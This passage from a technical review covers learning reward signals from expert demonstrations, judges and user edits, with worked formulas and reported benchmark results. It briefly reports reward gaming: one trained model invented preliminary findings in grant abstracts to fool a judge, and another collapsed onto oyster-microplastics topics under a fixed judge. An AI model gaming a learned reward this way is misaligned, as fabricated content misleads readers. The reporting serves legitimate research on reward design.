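where p<sub>θ</sub> is the copy in training. The reward of an answer thus depends on how much more likely the new model is to give it than the old one. The new model then answers the prompts itself, and the process repeats.

Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal round of training gives

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

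If 80 per cent of the dataset's answers are of kind A and the model starts at 20 per cent, then with λ = 2 the model's share of A rises to 50, 67 and 74 per cent over three rounds. With λ = 1 it reaches 80 per cent in one round. The share stops rising at 80 per cent even if A is always the better answer, because the ratio is then 1 for every answer and further training doesn't change the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how well the method can perform.

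SPIN's experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the same dataset. SPIN raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while two more passes of supervised fine-tuning in a similar setting added at most about one point. By the second round, SPIN also beat a model trained on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so a change of style alone is unlikely to explain the gains. But the answers SPIN treated as human came from OpenAI's models, so the experiment shows that a small model can learn from a stronger model's text, not how well the method works with text written by people.

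### The same method as inverse reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, used inverse reinforcement learning to derive nearly the same algorithm as SPIN. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely, when policies are penalized for drifting from the original model. They prove that this means raising the reward of the demonstrations while lowering the reward of the model's own answers, and that SPIN is a special case.

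Their simplest example has three possible answers, which the original model gives equally often, and a single demonstration of the third. Supervised fine-tuning moves all the probability to the third answer. If the learned reward has to lie between 0 and R and the penalty has weight β, their method gives it a probability of

$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}},$$

which is 79 per cent when R is twice β and 99 per cent when it is five times β. The engineer chooses both numbers, because the demonstration can't show how much better the third answer is.

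Li and colleagues also trained models on only the preferred answers from a dataset of answer pairs that people had judged. On new pairs, models trained with their methods gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning did the opposite. This is better evidence than success at recognising human-written text, because people had judged which answer was better.

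In a further test, they used an existing reward model as the "ground truth". A model trained with their method scored higher on it than one trained by supervised fine-tuning. But the test doesn't measure how far the learned reward departs from this "ground truth", because the existing reward model was used to select the 10,000 demonstrations and to score the trained model's answers. On the six benchmarks, their best version of a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.03, practically the same as the 61.02 from two rounds of SPIN.

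### Rewards for reasoning

Several recent methods try to learn from experts' worked solutions which reasoning is good. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* labels a model's solution good if its final answer agrees with the expert's and bad if it doesn't. It also labels expert solutions bad when errors have been deliberately inserted into them. Both groups then contain expert and model writing, so who wrote a solution no longer reliably predicts its label. The paper avoids ranking every expert solution above every model solution, on the grounds that this teaches style.

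The team tested three models on three sets of questions. The best of three versions of the learned reward led to more correct answers than supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations. On school arithmetic, one 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8 per cent with the learned reward and 70.1 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. The version that scored every token, instead of only the end of the solution, reached 38.4 per cent, which the team attribute to mistakes in the scores of individual tokens.

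When a question has one right answer, checking whether a response agrees with the expert's final answer works almost as well as using an answer key. The method can't separate style from quality in the same way for a reply to an annoyed customer, because such a reply has no final answer to match.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) drops this check and trains a critic to reason about which of two answers is the expert's. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* that this method was less accurate than training with a program that checks answers. Their own method closes this gap on some tasks. In it, a judge, which is a second language model, sees a prompt and a final answer and estimates the probability that the answer comes from the reference set. This probability is the model's only reward during training. They also keep training the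 judge, hoping that once the model has copied the superficial features of the reference answers, the judge will have to find deeper differences.

The method was tested on three tasks where a program can check the answers: multiplying four-digit numbers, completing code with an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The program was used only to measure the results. The table gives the percentage of successful answers.

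| Training | Multiplication | Arithmetic code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Reward from the checking program | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Reward from a small judge | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Reward from a larger judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

The comparison somewhat favours the judges, because Bou and colleagues trained the models that learned from the judges for longer than the ones that used the checking program. For chemical formulas, simple copying worked best.

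These tasks have a known true reward, so the team could measure how closely the judge's scores matched it. Larger judges' scores tracked the size of the model's errors more closely. In multiplication, this held even when the judge could hardly tell the model's answers from the reference answers. The log ratio helps explain why. The references are never wrong, so an ideal judge gives every wrong product a probability of 0. If the model is right in a share a of its attempts, the ideal judge gives the right product a probability of 1/(1 + a), which falls from 1 to 0.5 as the model improves. The reward for the right product therefore shrinks but stays higher than the reward for a wrong one.

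Multiplication is an easy case because each problem has a single right answer, so correct answers can't differ in style. In the code task, several expressions can be correct, and the judge could still tell the model's solutions from the references. Bou and colleagues suggest that the model may have favoured correct solutions that differed from the references. A judge that penalises such solutions has learned about the reference author's habits.

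### Writing that looks real

Open-ended writing has no known true reward to compare with, so Bou and colleagues measured whether a model's text could pass as genuine. In their last experiment, a model wrote abstracts for US medical research grants from the titles alone. People with, or studying for, a biomedical doctorate saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to identify the generated one. They wrongly picked the real one 55 per cent of the time after the model's training, compared with 44 per cent before it and 21 to 37 per cent for three leading commercial models.

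The experiment shows that the model learned to write abstracts that resemble the references, but not that its proposals were good. After training, its abstracts often used preliminary findings to motivate their hypotheses, although the model had only a title to work from. Real abstracts contain such findings, so the model was rewarded for inventing them. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the model and the judge.

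A fixed judge can lead to stranger results. In a related experiment, the team rewarded a model whenever a fixed judge mistook its abstract for a real biomedical one. The judge was given the subject area and a real abstract for comparison. By the end, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge continued to train, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied.

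### Assuming a simple reward instead of a simple expert

Supervised fine-tuning has good guarantees if the expert's policy belongs to a small, known set, which Joshi and colleagues argue is a strong assumption. A hard mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and a model of the expert has to predict which one the expert will write. The criterion for correctness may be much simpler. They therefore assume that the true reward belongs to a finite set ℛ of candidates, and let the expert choose among correct answers in any way.

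Under this assumption, fitting the demonstrations is not enough to ensure correct answers. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One candidate reward accepts only 0, the other accepts both, and the expert always answers 0. Both candidates fit any number of these demonstrations, and answering 0 is correct under both. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood training over all policies that are correct under at least one candidate can still lead to answering 1 on new questions, which is wrong every time if the true reward accepts only 0.

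Their algorithm generalises this caution. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm gives the answer for which the accepting candidates have the greatest total weight. It then receives the expert's answer, removes every candidate that rejects that answer, and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the algorithm's answer. The algorithm never receives feedback on whether its answer was right.

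The proof for an expert who is always correct takes three steps. The program's answer had at least as much support as the expert's, so doubling never adds more weight than removal takes away, and the total never exceeds |ℛ|, the number of candidates. The true reward always accepts the expert's answer, so it stays in the set, and its weight doubles with every mistake the program makes. After M mistakes its weight is 2<sup>M</sup>, so

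$$M\le\log_2|\mathcal R|.$$

With 1,024 candidates the program makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it answers and however many correct answers each one has.

Joshi and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for new questions. After m demonstrations from a flawless expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal R|+12\log(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

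With 1,024 candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, the learner is guaranteed, at 95 per cent confidence, to give at most about 2.2 wrong answers in 100. If the expert makes mistakes, the guarantee is relative to the expert's performance rather than to perfect answers. The gap between learner and expert then generally shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of demonstrations.

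The learner can do well without identifying the true reward. In the example with answers 0 and 1, it never finds out whether 1 is acceptable. Joshi and colleagues think recovering a good reward model from demonstrations alone may be impossible. Their algorithm is far from practical for language models, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward model.

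### What an edit reveals

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats an edited draft as two separate sources of feedback. An engineer can use supervised fine-tuning to train the language model on the edited text, as if it were a demonstration. The engineer can also rank the edited text above the draft and train on the pair with a preference method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model.

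According to the paper, edit pairs differ from ordinary preference data, in which the model usually produces both answers independently. Both answers in an ordinary pair have the same author, so authorship can't explain which one wins. In an edit pair, the winner is always the answer with a person's changes.

Editors also start from the draft, whereas the formula for robot corrections assumed an expert who ignores the learner's attempt. If p(y) is the probability that the model drafts text y, and E(y′ | y) is the probability that an editor turns y into y′, the learned rewards that best fit the pairs of these two texts satisfy

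$$\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')=\log\frac{p(y')\,E(y\mid y')}{p(y)\,E(y'\mid y)}.$$

The difference depends on how often editors make a change compared with how often they make the reverse change. How much the change improves the text affects the difference only by affecting how often editors make each change.

This is a problem when some faults are easier to fix than others. Suppose half of the company's drafts end with the stock phrase and half give the wrong date. Staff delete the phrase from 90 per cent of the drafts that have it, but they correct only 20 per cent of the wrong dates because checking a date means phoning the depot. They add the phrase to 0.1 per cent of the drafts without it and change 0.1 per cent of the right dates to wrong ones. The learned reward is then 6.8 points for leaving out the phrase and 5.3 for giving the right date, although customers care far more about the date.

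Supervised fine-tuning on the edited replies also teaches the model to give the wrong dates that staff leave in place. Ranking each edited reply above its draft doesn't directly reward those dates, because both texts contain them. But if staff never checked dates, the pairs would contain no evidence that correct dates matter.

*HelpSteer3* (2025) separates finding faults from fixing them. Three to five people comment on how helpful an answer is, and a different group edits the answer to follow their comments. Because the commenters don't have to make the edits, they can mention faults that would take a lot of work to fix. Editors may still skip the hard comments, and comparing the comments with the edits would show which ones. The project, which drew on more than 7,000 annotators, uses the data to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits accordingly, so the edits serve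 mainly as demonstrations of how to edit.

An edit shows only what the editor did, so someone else has to judge whether the text improved. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) tests a reward model of writing quality this way. Experts read a first draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the edited version that the reward model scored highest, then ranked the three by overall quality. For one paragraph, about a writer handing a first novel to their father, they ranked the reward model's choice first and the draft last. This ranking checks the reward model against readers' opinions, but readers, like editors, may miss a factual error because checking takes effort.

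No published study appears to compare a reward learned from edits with a known true reward, as Metz and colleagues did for simulated robot corrections. Researchers could do this using long multiplication with written working. A program could act as the editor, correcting an error only when the fix takes few steps, and researchers could then check whether the learned reward penalises the errors it left uncorrected.
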